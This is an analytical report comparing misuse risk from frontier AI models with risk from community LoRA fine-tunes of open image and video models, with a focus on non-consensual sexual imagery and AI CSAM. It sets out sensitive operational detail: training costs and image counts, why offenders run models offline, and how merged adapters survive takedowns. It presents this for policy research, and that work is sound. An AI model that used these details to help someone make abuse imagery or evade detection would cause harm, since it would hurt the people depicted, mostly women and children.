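# Does AI misuse risk come from frontier general models or small community fine-tunes?

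## What separates a frontier general model from a community fine-tune?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm people. Since about 2023, governments, companies and researchers have disagreed about which models pose most of the danger. Much AI policy concentrates on the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on the reasoning that the most capable systems can do the most damage. Researchers who study sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made sexual depictions of real people) worry mostly about small adaptations that hobbyists make to freely downloadable image and video models. Hobbyists make these adaptations at home for almost no money and share them online.

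### The vocabulary

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training runs data through that structure and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Companies reach that amount in months by running thousands of chips at once.

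A base model is one that a developer trains from scratch on broad data and that others can then adapt. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it does better on a particular task or subject. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the harmless example of someone who wants better pictures of livestock and trains an image model further on photographs of cows. The most important kind of fine-tuning here is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file. A community fine-tune is any such adaptation that users make and share, usually through a hosting site such as Civitai or Hugging Face.

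Whether users can fine-tune a model freely depends on how the developer released it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or alter it on their own machine. A hosted model stays on a company's servers, where the company can filter requests, keep logs and suspend accounts. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five consequences of releasing weights: more people get access, they can customise the model more freely, they can run it locally, the developer cannot take it back, and the developer cannot see what people do with it. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, but they set the terms and monitor how customers do it.

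AI CSAM is child sexual abuse material made or altered with AI, whether or not it depicts a real child. In this report, NCII (non-consensual intimate imagery) means sexual images of identifiable people, made with AI and without their consent. The two categories overlap when the victim is a real child, and some researchers count AI CSAM as a form of NCII. A nudify app is a consumer service that turns a photo of a clothed person into a sexual image, so its users don't need to run a model themselves.

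Misuse also differs from accidents, in which a system fails or behaves in ways nobody intended. The distinction matters here because a good part of the case for regulating the largest models concerns accidents, and that part is irrelevant to who misuses which models.

### Four properties in one question

The distinction between frontier general models and community fine-tunes combines four properties: size (the compute used in training), generality (the range of tasks the model can do), openness (whether people can download the weights) and specialisation (whether someone has tuned the model for one use). The stereotypical frontier model is large, general, hosted and unspecialised, and the stereotypical fine-tune is small, narrow, downloadable and specialised, but real systems combine these properties in other ways too.

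| Example | Size | Generality | Weights | Specialised for one use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier assistant (GPT-4 at its release) | Very large | Broad | Hosted | No |
| Hosted general model with weak filters (xAI's Grok, with its image tools) | Very large | Broad | Hosted | No |
| Open-weight frontier language model (DeepSeek-R1) | Very large | Broad | Open | No |
| Open image base model (Stable Diffusion, Flux) | Small beside a frontier language model | Broad, within images | Open | No |
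| LoRA made from that image model | Tiny add-on, useless without the base | Mostly the base model's | Usually open | Yes: one person, style or subject |

The first two rows look identical, so these properties alone don't fully describe a model. A company that hosts a model can filter its use but may choose not to. xAI chose to let Grok's video tool produce sexual content, and in late December 2025 users used Grok to edit images of people who had not consented, according to an update to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-R1 is hard to classify because it has the size and breadth of a frontier model but is as open as a community fine-tune, so either side could cite its misuse as evidence.

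Size is also a poor basis for comparing models that produce different kinds of output. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this among the known defects of training compute as a measure, because models for text, images and other media use vastly different amounts of it. The best image generator in the world can use far less training compute than a middling language model.

The LoRA file in the last row does nothing without its base model. Loaded together, the two form a system that draws one subject much better and can still draw nearly everything else, so a system can be both specialised and general. Its size also depends on whether one counts only the add-on, which is trivial, or the combined system, which includes all the compute that went into the base. Heim and Koessler, writing about general-purpose models, say fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute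 of the original training run, and they recommend leaving it out of the count. A LoRA trained on a few dozen photographs would normally take far less than that.

A fine-tune inherits most of its ability from its base model. Twenty photographs can teach an image model a particular face, but its ability to render perspective, lighting and hanging cloth comes from the base model's training. Funded companies paid for that training: Stability AI for Stable Diffusion, Black Forest Labs for Flux, and Alibaba for the Wan family of video models. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads to Civitai of models for depicting real people jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. They interpret the jump as the effect of a better and more adaptable base, which is plausible, but the timing alone can't establish it.

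Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain. A few developers release base models, and a handful of platforms host them. Many users modify the models and upload the results, which others modify again, and some of the variants end up in consumer apps. The two supposed sources of risk are therefore linked, since the hobbyist is building on a model that a company released. However, that company is often not a frontier language model developer, which affects which rules apply to it.

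### The frontier-first claim

The frontier-first claim is that the most capable general-purpose models pose the greatest misuse risk. Its clearest early source in AI policy is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from research institutes, universities, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (broad, adaptable base models) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety.

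They argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly as developers build more capable models, and that tests may miss them. Once a model is in use, determined people find ways around its safeguards. Models also spread through open release, imitation or theft. Training a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars by their 2023 estimate, while running it costs very little, so far more people can afford to misuse a dangerous model than to create one. They conclude that regulators should step in early, with the few developers who can train such models. Three of their four examples of dangerous abilities are plainly matters of misuse: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing tailored disinformation, and mounting catastrophic cyberattacks. The fourth, evading human control, belongs mostly with accidents.

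Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded narrow models from their definition of frontier AI, even dangerous ones. They reasoned that someone who builds a model to search for toxic compounds intends the harm or should foresee it, so existing law can deal with that person, and where it can't, legislators should urgently amend it. A broad model counts as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it into a severe threat, but this criterion covers the base model and not the fine-tuned version.

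But Anderljung and colleagues reserve "severe" for significant physical harm, or disruption of key societal functions on a global scale. Sexual abuse imagery does not fit that description well, however many victims it has. It is absent from the frontier agenda because of that definition, not because they found the harm to be small.

Policymakers took up the idea within weeks. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the text in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the commitments that concern particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than any then released, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and two other language models as the benchmarks for text and DALL-E 2 for images. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit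 focus on frontier models was notable in itself. These commitments did not cover Stable Diffusion, which had already been public for eleven months, and Stability AI was not among the seven signatories. Three days after the announcement, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank with two people among the white paper's authors, remarked that the commitments seemed to miss narrower systems and that regulating those would matter as well.

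Some of the same companies founded an industry body that month, the Frontier Model Forum, which used a similar definition. Its founding announcement, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum*, limits the term to large-scale models that exceed the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Forum's *Our mission* now gives a looser definition, which covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Under both definitions, a model can stop counting as frontier when newer models surpass it, though it can still do as much harm as before.

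In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which says "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Its definition of the frontier also includes "relevant specific narrow AI", but only where it matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models.

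Heim and Koessler link capability to danger most directly, writing that "higher capabilities also mean higher risks to society". One reason is that many abilities can be used for good or harm. The other is that people will use and rely on capable models more widely, so a failure would do more harm. Only the first reason is about misuse. They also concede that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, which they leave partly to other rules.

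None of these authors quite wrote that frontier models pose the greatest misuse risk. Anderljung and colleagues called frontier regulation one part of a broader policy portfolio and wanted governments to urgently address the harms of existing systems. The stronger claim becomes an assumption when policymakers build the frontier part of the portfolio first and are slow to build the rest.

### The fine-tune claim

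The rival claim is that narrow, cheap adaptations of open-weight models account for most of the documented harm from at least one kind of misuse, AI-made sexual abuse imagery. This claim is narrower than the first and, at least in principle, easier to check.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material were "principally enabled by a small number of models" whose developers trained them on web data that included pornography, released the weights and did too little to safeguard them. They add that fine-tuned derivatives, rather than the originals, are a major contributor to misuse, which is a weaker claim than saying that derivatives account for most of it. Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants for depicting real people, downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Not all of these variants were intended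 for sexual images, and Hawkins and colleagues state that nobody can work out from such platforms how many abusive images people have made.

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, extends the doubt about frontier-first policy beyond sexual imagery. He simulated the computing power one person would need to run disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, sexual extortion and similar campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters, and found that consumer-grade hardware would be enough for nearly all of them. However, his argument is about model size. The language models he considers are small and general and need not be fine-tuned for abuse, so his findings could hold even if the fine-tune claim is false. Puri also grants that no one has fully shown that models of that size are good enough for the campaigns he simulated.

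### Two different measures

"Greatest risk" and "most documented harm" measure different things. Risk is an estimate of future harm that combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. In an invented example, a model that creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people has an expected toll of a thousand deaths a year, but there would very probably be no deaths to document for decades. Documented harm includes only past cases that somebody discovered, recognised as the work of AI and reported, so it overrepresents harms that are easy to see. For example, researchers can count files in a public repository, but not the images that people make on a home computer.

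Both claims could therefore be true. Proof that fine-tunes produce most AI CSAM would not change how worried we should be about engineered pandemics, and alarming results from a test of a frontier model's biology skills are not evidence about who makes the abuse images.

Either way, the model also has to be compared with the tools people already had. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools and defences already allow. People made fake sexual images in Photoshop long before Stable Diffusion, and anyone could look up facts about pathogens on the web before chatbots existed. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse in early 2024, including NCII and biological weapons, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk of open models.

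## How does fine-tuning give an open image model a new subject, and what does it cost?

A fine-tune adds more to what people could already do with Photoshop if its pictures are more convincing and if making it takes less skill, time and money. Both factors depend on how image models work.

### From noise to picture

Most image models are diffusion models. To train one, a developer adds random noise to a captioned image and has the network estimate that noise. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the real noise. After about a billion rounds of this, on pictures of nearly everything, the network is good at separating noise from image. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the estimated noise until a clean image is left, which takes a few dozen steps or more.

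Running diffusion on every pixel is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described the method behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first trained a separate network to compress images into a much smaller grid and rebuild them afterwards, then ran diffusion on the small grid. If the compression shrinks each side eightfold, a 512 by 512 image becomes a 64 by 64 grid, with one sixty-fourth as many positions to process. They wanted people without large computing budgets to be able to use such models, and this compression is a large part of why a home computer can run one.

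Another network turns the prompt into lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. At every step, cross-attention layers inside the diffusion network compare each region of the half-finished picture with each list and bring in information from the lists that fit best. If the prompt is "a brown dog on a beach", the region that is turning into a dog takes the most information from "brown" and "dog".

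### Two thin matrices

A model trained this way can draw dogs, but it can't draw a particular family's dog, because no caption is detailed enough to specify that animal. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) got around this by retraining every layer of the model on three to five photographs of the subject, each captioned with a rare word that served as the dog's name, followed by "dog". Retraining took about five minutes on an A100 GPU, but each new subject required another full-sized copy of the model.

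LoRA avoids the full-sized copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it at Microsoft for language models, and it works on image models in the same way. The weights of a layer form a matrix, W, and the layer multiplies its input, x, by that matrix. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. LoRA leaves W frozen, trains two thin matrices called A and B, and adds their product:

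output = Wx + BAx

The widest attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 have a width of 1,280, so a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix W holds 1,638,400 numbers. If the person training the adapter chooses a "rank" of 16, A has 16 rows and 1,280 columns, and B has 1,280 rows and 16 columns. Each holds 20,480 numbers, so training adjusts 40,960 numbers, 2.5% as many as W holds. The product BA is 1,280 by 1,280, so the program can add it to W. But BA can't be just any matrix of that size, because A reduces the layer's 1,280 inputs to 16 numbers and B computes the whole correction from those 16. Training starts with B set to zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

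Hu and colleagues guessed that such a narrow correction would be enough because adapting a trained model to a new task changes its weights in only a few independent directions. Their experiments supported this. In GPT-3, a correction of rank one or two could be enough for a matrix whose full rank was 12,288.

An adapter that teaches a model a new face can also be very small. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of nearly 65,000 rank-1 adapters, each trained to reproduce one synthetic face. Each adapter consists of 99,648 numbers. The core network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023), or about 8,600 for every one in the adapter. At two bytes per number, an adapter takes up about 200 kilobytes, less than most phone photographs. Faces were an easy case here, though, because the base model was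 itself a community fine-tune already optimised for realistic portraits.

### What the base model must already know

An adapter can be this small because it supplies only what is new, such as a likeness, a style or an unfamiliar object. Ruiz and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning relies on what the base model has already learned. They fine-tuned Google's Imagen model on five subjects, changing only the ordinary noun in the captions. With the right noun ("backpack" for a backpack), the results scored 0.74 on a measure of resemblance to the real object. The score fell to 0.45 with a wrong noun and 0.30 with no noun. When they called a backpack a "can", some of the backpacks came out cylindrical. The right noun gave better results because it let the training draw on what the model had already learned about that kind of object.

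Ruiz and colleagues also gave the method four photographs of a cat, all taken from the front, and it produced plausible pictures of that cat from behind. The photographs didn't show the cat's back, so the model must have filled it in from its earlier training on images of cats. It did worse with rarer subjects, and it sometimes failed to draw unusual settings such as the International Space Station. They tested full retraining rather than LoRA, but a LoRA has far fewer numbers in which to store anything, so it probably depends on the base model at least as heavily.

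Acquiring that general knowledge took a lot of computation. Podell and colleagues trained SDXL, Stability AI's larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, in several stages. The first stage alone ran for 600,000 steps of 2,048 images each, so the network processed about 1.2 billion images, counting repeats.

The base model can also combine things it learned separately. If its training images included dogs and spacesuits, it can generate the torn-eared dog in a spacesuit, although no such photograph exists. This is useful to illustrators, but it also means that developers who filter training data have to consider combinations of concepts as well as single ones.

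The division of labour isn't strict, however. Black Forest Labs suggests in its documentation that users train adapters for concepts, objects or patterns that the base model's training data covered poorly. This is mathematically possible because a higher rank restricts the correction less, and at full rank across all the layers LoRA comes close to ordinary fine-tuning. Europol (2026), the EU's police agency, told member states in a technical report that offenders train some adapters on existing abuse material. So gaps in the base model's knowledge are an obstacle, but people with suitable images can fill at least some of them. Europol still attributes the fast evolution of AI CSAM primarily to better open base models, and secondarily to the people who adapt them.

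### What a fine-tune costs

The main constraint is graphics memory, the memory on the chip that does the training. Full fine-tuning has to store every weight, along with the latest correction to each weight and some running averages that guide the next correction. LoRA stores corrections and averages only for the small matrices. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the size of the resulting file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The memory fell much less because the whole base model still has to stay in memory while the adapter trains. The hardware a hobbyist needs therefore depends mostly on the size of the base model.

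The best-documented measurements come from a harmless example. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) describes teaching Flux the style of the art nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. Full fine-tuning would have needed an estimated 120 GB of graphics memory. Standard LoRA used 26 GB, and LoRA on a compressed copy of the base model used about 9 GB. The compressed run trained 4.7 million of the model's 11.9 billion parameters (0.04%) and took 41 minutes on an RTX 4090, a top-end gaming card with 24 GB. It would take about four hours on a slower chip that Google offers free online.

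The most quoted figures for fine-tuning a model on a real person's likeness come from Hawkins and colleagues: as few as 20 images, 24 GB of graphics memory and around 15 minutes. They didn't measure these themselves, since for ethical reasons they generated no images with the models they studied. The image count comes from uploaders' descriptions of their models and from guidance on Civitai, and the time and memory figures come from a YouTube tutorial. These are advertised minimums, and some of the most popular models reportedly used around 200 images. Hawkins and colleagues also conclude that a consumer-grade laptop is enough, which is optimistic for a job that needs 24 GB of graphics memory, though Hugging Face's compressed run would fit on many more machines.

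The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) gives almost the same numbers, 20 to 30 existing images and as little as 15 minutes. The report describes no training test, and the figures match so closely that both sets may come from the same hobbyist guides, so they should not be counted as two independent confirmations.

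Europol gives a higher estimate, reporting that "around 100 good images" currently produce impressive results. The quality of the results, it says, depends on how many images are used and how good they are. It also says that full fine-tuning of models such as SDXL and Flux takes specialised hardware that most offenders don't have, which fits Hugging Face's estimate of 120 GB. If that is right, most offenders can adapt the larger models only because of LoRA.

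One of these image counts is a minimum for a recognisable result and the other describes a good one, so they don't really conflict. Nobody in this group has published a test of how quality improves with the number of photographs. The difference mainly affects who can become a target, since an actor has thousands of pictures online and a private person may have a few dozen.

Fine-tuning costs very little money on any of these accounts. Stephen Batifol of Black Forest Labs (Batifol (2026), in *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes*) estimates that a run on one of the company's smaller models takes about an hour and roughly $0.50 in rented computing. A starter guide for the same model, *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B*, gives half an hour for about 20 images, at the same price. The company has an interest in making its product look easy to adapt, but even if the true cost were ten times higher,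 it would still be only $5. These figures exclude the hours a beginner spends learning and any failed attempts. Europol thinks step-by-step tutorials have also lowered the skill barrier, so that making AI CSAM is no longer confined to technically advanced users.

Adapters may become even easier to make. Grävinghoff and colleagues trained a network on about 5,700 of the face adapters, and it could then produce an adapter for a new invented face in a single pass, without photographs or a training run. They used only synthetic faces, but they warn that combining their method with an existing technique for turning a single photograph into an adapter could in principle extend it to real people. They argue that anyone who makes an adapter of a real person should be required to get that person's consent first.

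### Why adapters spread, and why nobody can recall them

*LoRAShield* (2025) reports that a full image model is often larger than 5 GB, while a LoRA is typically about 100 MB. A hobbyist can keep one base model and dozens of LoRAs on an ordinary disk, and can send a LoRA to someone else for free. Of the models for depicting real people that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai, 80% were tagged as LoRAs.

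Users can also swap one adapter for another or load several together, for instance one for the torn-eared dog and one for the Mucha style. Europol reports that offenders do both. It is less clear how common this is among ordinary users. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 24 days of records from Alibaba's commercial image service in late 2024. About 22% of the records involved an adapter, but only 1.6% involved more than one, and the maximum was six. People who run models at home may behave differently from a company's customers. Combining adapters doesn't always work, because each is a correction trained without reference to the others. Grävinghoff and colleagues call the result "a heuristic and unstable blend".

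This modularity is limited because an adapter fits only the base model it was trained on and that model's close relatives. BA is a correction to the specific numbers in W, so it is useless on a model where those numbers are very different. When a better base model comes out, the community has to train its adapters again, although this is quick and inexpensive.

Everything so far can happen on a computer with no internet connection, so there is no company to refuse a request or keep a record of it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) concludes that once someone has downloaded a model, "there is no central authority capable of restricting its use". Europol found that offenders mostly advise one another to run models only on their own machines. Renting a chip for 50 cents would involve a company, which might keep a record.

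The same features make adapters hard to recall. A hosting site can delete its copy, but the Internet Watch Foundation notes that people who already have the file can keep using it offline and share it privately. A user can also merge an adapter into its base model by calculating W + BA once and saving the result. The merged model looks ordinary, is the usual size, and is unaffected if the original adapter is deleted. Anyone who still has the photographs and the base model can also train the adapter again.

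Removing these files from public sites still has some effect, because most people who use them apparently don't make them. The models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai averaged about 430 downloads each. Taking a file down stops further downloads from that site but doesn't delete copies people have already saved.

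## Which models do offenders and deepfake makers use?

Fine-tuning is cheap enough for abusers to use, but that doesn't show that they do. Police analysts and a charity have looked for evidence in offenders' forums. Academic researchers have counted files on public sites, and one group tried to trace posted images to the models that made them.

### Dark-web forums

In its March 2026 technical report, Europol names Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux as the most popular base models among offenders who run their own image generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, but forum users still recommend it to beginners and to people with weak computers. Alibaba's Wan is gaining popularity for turning still images into video. All four models are open-weight.

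Europol also supports the fine-tune claim almost without qualification, stating that the base models are not suitable for making AI CSAM but the fine-tuned versions are. A specialist group at INTERPOL found forum users mentioning hundreds of LoRAs and other models. One board solely for AI CSAM had more than 165,000 registered accounts on 6 March 2026. Europol points out that this is not a count of separate people, and it also doesn't measure how many of them make anything.

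The ranking of base models doesn't include percentages. It also covers only the people Europol calls "owners" of AI CSAM models, who by definition already have their own model, so a survey of which models they use could hardly find that they use a hosted service.

The Internet Watch Foundation looks at a wider range of material and still calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 models available on one dark-web forum. Some reproduced the faces of identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers or young sports celebrities, and others produced particular kinds of sexual content. The charity had earlier found one offender sharing links to fine-tuned models of 128 victims, and its analysts believe this person is still active. One skilled person can therefore supply many others, but these figures don't measure how often anyone uses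 each model.

Offenders fear that a hosted service could identify them, which makes their stated preference believable. Some forums ban users who try to make AI CSAM with hosted services, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, and the board with 165,000 accounts forbids requests for online generators. But these rules suggest that some users do try hosted services, and anyone who breaks the rules has good reason to keep quiet about it, so forums are a poor place to measure how much offenders use hosted models. In January 2026, the charity's analysts did see someone post images and attribute them to xAI's Grok, but they could not verify the claim.

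Some offenders use neither frontier general models nor small community fine-tunes. Hugh Nelson, who was convicted in Britain in 2024, used a commercial 3D-modelling program with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, some of which he sold.

### Models of real people on public sites

The evidence from the open web is mostly about adults. Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 35,000 models for depicting real people, almost all from a single search for everything on Civitai tagged "Celebrity". Separately, they read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged that 2,083 were for depicting an identifiable person. The much-quoted finding that 96% of deepfake models target women is based on those 2,083. It probably holds for the larger set too, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity"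 models depicted a woman. The researchers found no models for photorealistic images of children, so this is evidence about NCII and not about AI CSAM.

It is harder to tell how many of the models were meant for sexual images. About 5,000 of the "Celebrity" models (14.5%) had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw" ("not safe for work", meaning explicit material). Among the 2,083 hand-checked models, 257 also showed signs of a sexual purpose, usually because the person depicted worked in pornography. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders were hiding their purpose, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, though the tags could also mean that most users wanted harmless pictures of film stars. Either way, the person who downloads a LoRA decides what to draw with it, whatever the uploader intended.

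Flux quickly became popular for depicting real people. About 29% of the Flux variants in the hand-checked sample were for this purpose, against 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. People downloaded the Flux ones from Civitai 722,000 times in about five months, nearly as often as they had downloaded the Stable Diffusion ones in two years (759,000). Later researchers have cited these figures as evidence that the two families outrank all others, but Hawkins and colleagues chose them in advance because they were popular. The figures can therefore be used to compare Flux with Stable Diffusion, but not to rank the two against other families.

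Production was concentrated. About 2,800 accounts had uploaded a "Celebrity" model. Half had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975.

Civitai also ran a marketplace where users offered small payments for things they wanted others to make. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA, a tool the buyer could reuse, and 30% asked for finished images. The average payment for explicit requests was $6.

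Explicit requests made up 48% of the total and more than half of each week's requests by September 2024. That figure is a little too broad here, because Civitai's labels put graphic violence in the same category as partial nudity. More importantly, most of these requests did not involve real people. Ghosh and colleagues found 323 requests for depictions of real individuals, 289 of them women, and classed only 24 as explicit, or one in 200 of all requests. The true number of people who wanted sexual deepfakes was probably higher, since Civitai's rules gave them a reason to request an innocent-looking LoRA of an actress and generate the sexual images elsewhere. But the marketplace is much better evidence of demand for custom pornography, and for LoRAs to make it, than of demand for pornography depicting real people.

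Both datasets predate May 2025, when Civitai banned models of real people altogether, so neither describes what is on the site now.

### Does a model's share reflect sexual use or general popularity?

The main evidence for video comes from Kamachee and colleagues, who studied the ten open-weight video model families most downloaded from Hugging Face in October 2025. They searched for each family's name in three general and three explicit AI forums on Reddit, and among the models on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. They also counted the videos on Civitai made with each family. For each measure, they compared a family's share of the explicit results with its share of the rest. The table gives both percentages, explicit share first, for the four families they describe as disproportionately used for explicit content.

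| Model family | Reddit search results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40 / 16 | 62 / 41 | 94 / 91 |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 46 / 24 | 8 / 9 | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 6 / 9 | 16 / 24 | 5 / 3 |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | Under 1 / 11 | 6 / 3 | 1 / 6 |

Wan accounts for 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai and 91% of the other videos there. If users simply chose the best free model, regardless of sexual content, Wan would still have about 91% of the explicit videos, so sexual use adds only three or four percentage points to its share. On Reddit, by contrast, Wan's share of results in the explicit forums is two and a half times its share in the general ones.

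The 94% figure shows which tool people use, whatever the reason. The comparison between the two shares is more relevant to whether Alibaba's choices made Wan unusually attractive for pornography, and the evidence for that is moderate. Only Wan stands out consistently. The evidence is weaker for the other three families because each has a higher explicit share on one measure and a lower one on every other available measure.

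The Reddit figures also count mentions, and some of the names are ordinary words. One of the ten families is called Cosmos, and searching for that word in a forum about AI art presumably returns many posts about pictures of space.

Kamachee and colleagues did not search for NCII itself, for legal and ethical reasons, and assumed that models popular for explicit content in general are also popular for NCII. They defend this by noting that none of the model families seemed to be used mainly for cartoons, which would have been the obvious reason to doubt the assumption. The assumption is reasonable as far as capability goes, because a model that can animate an invented naked person can usually animate a real one. But the marketplace data suggest that demand for explicit content in general and demand for NCII can differ greatly in size.

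The study deliberately included only open-weight models in its ten families, so the shares can't show that open models are used more than hosted ones. When the researchers repeated the Reddit search with xAI's hosted video generator included, it accounted for 12.7% of the results in the explicit forums. That was in November 2025, before the mass misuse of Grok that winter.

### Tracing images back to models

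Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, came closer to measuring abuse directly. For 41 days in early 2026, they collected everything posted on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual images of others. After they removed ordinary photographs and other irrelevant files, 15,902 images and 8,203 videos of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) remained. They attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and another 15% to Flux. Wan accounted for two-thirds of the videos.

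These are the only figures here that describe finished abusive images, and they agree with the rest on which open models matter. The image attributions are estimates from a commercial detector that examines a picture and ranks the models most likely to have made it. The detector isn't effective on photographs in which AI has altered only the clothing, of which there were 2,363. It also identifies only a family of models, and can't establish whether the maker added a LoRA. An attribution to Wan doesn't necessarily mean that the maker ran the model on their own computer, since Cui and colleagues quote prices for using newer Wan models through a paid online service.

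Their findings about the victims matter most for the fine-tune claim. Private individuals appeared in 56% of the items, and requests for them outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one. The 56% figure is uncertain because the software that sorted celebrities from others was right 88% of the time in a check of 100 images. Yet the fine-tuned models that users shared on the board were overwhelmingly of female celebrities, so most of the people whom users asked for had no ready-made model.

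Someone could have trained a LoRA privately for each victim, but Cui and colleagues report that makers typically produce the videos from one innocent photograph and a written instruction. The Internet Watch Foundation likewise reports that offenders making AI CSAM used to need a LoRA to depict a specific child, whereas some newer models can do it from a single reference image with no further training.

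This weakens one part of the fine-tune claim. A person-specific LoRA was the standard way to depict someone when Hawkins and colleagues collected their data at the end of 2024, and it may still give the best likeness when plenty of photographs exist. But a count of such files misses victims whose abusers made images without one. Fine-tuning can still teach a model sexual content that its developer left out or suppressed. Kamachee and colleagues found thousands of LoRAs on Civitai that make video models more consistent or more specialised for explicit material. Each of these can be used for any victim, so a few files could account for many images.

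### What runs inside a nudify app?

People who use a nudify app don't choose a model. According to a summary by Cui and colleagues, Gibson and colleagues audited 20 paid nudify websites and found that users needed almost no technical skill.

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) describes inpainting, a well-understood technique in which a model replaces part of an image with generated content that fits the rest. Photo editors use it to remove strangers from holiday pictures, but it can also remove clothes. Nudify tools became noticeably more common from 2017, five years before Stable Diffusion, although Kamachee and colleagues describe the early ones as inefficient, hard to use or unconvincing.

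It is much less clear which models the apps run today. Kamachee and colleagues place the apps at the end of the open-weight supply chain, and there are good reasons to think this is often true. An open model costs nothing to license, and no supplier can cut off an app that breaks its rules. Suitable models are also easy to find. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by AI Forensics, a European watchdog, in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain request. An app developer could start from one of those without training anything. These are reasons for a developer to choose an open model, but nobody has shown what most of the apps do.

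Nudify apps reveal little about which models they use. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (2026) found 135 apps with nudify functions that test accounts for a 13-year-old could reach in Apple's and Google's stores. One app the project tested advertises talking avatars and dance videos, has more than 10 million downloads, and offers a video model under its own brand name. A company that brands a model this way may have trained it, adapted an open one, or paid for access to another company's closed one. Outsiders see only the input photograph and the output image, so it is an open question whether some nudify apps send their users' photographs to a closed commercial model, perhaps without its owner knowing what the app does.

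The number of apps doesn't show how many models are in use either, because hundreds of apps from one network could easily share a single model. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers traced a network of more than 400 apps and websites to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. The apps looked like harmless tools until someone installed them.

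Estimates of the size of the business vary enormously, for a similar reason. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) puts the nudify economy at up to $36 million a year. The Tech Transparency Project reports that the 135 apps it lists have made $3.9 billion in total, from 5.5 billion downloads. The average of about 41 million downloads per app suggests that the list includes very popular photo and video editors that people mostly use for other purposes. If so, a good deal of nudifying may happen in general-purpose products not built for abuse.

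### How far the sources agree

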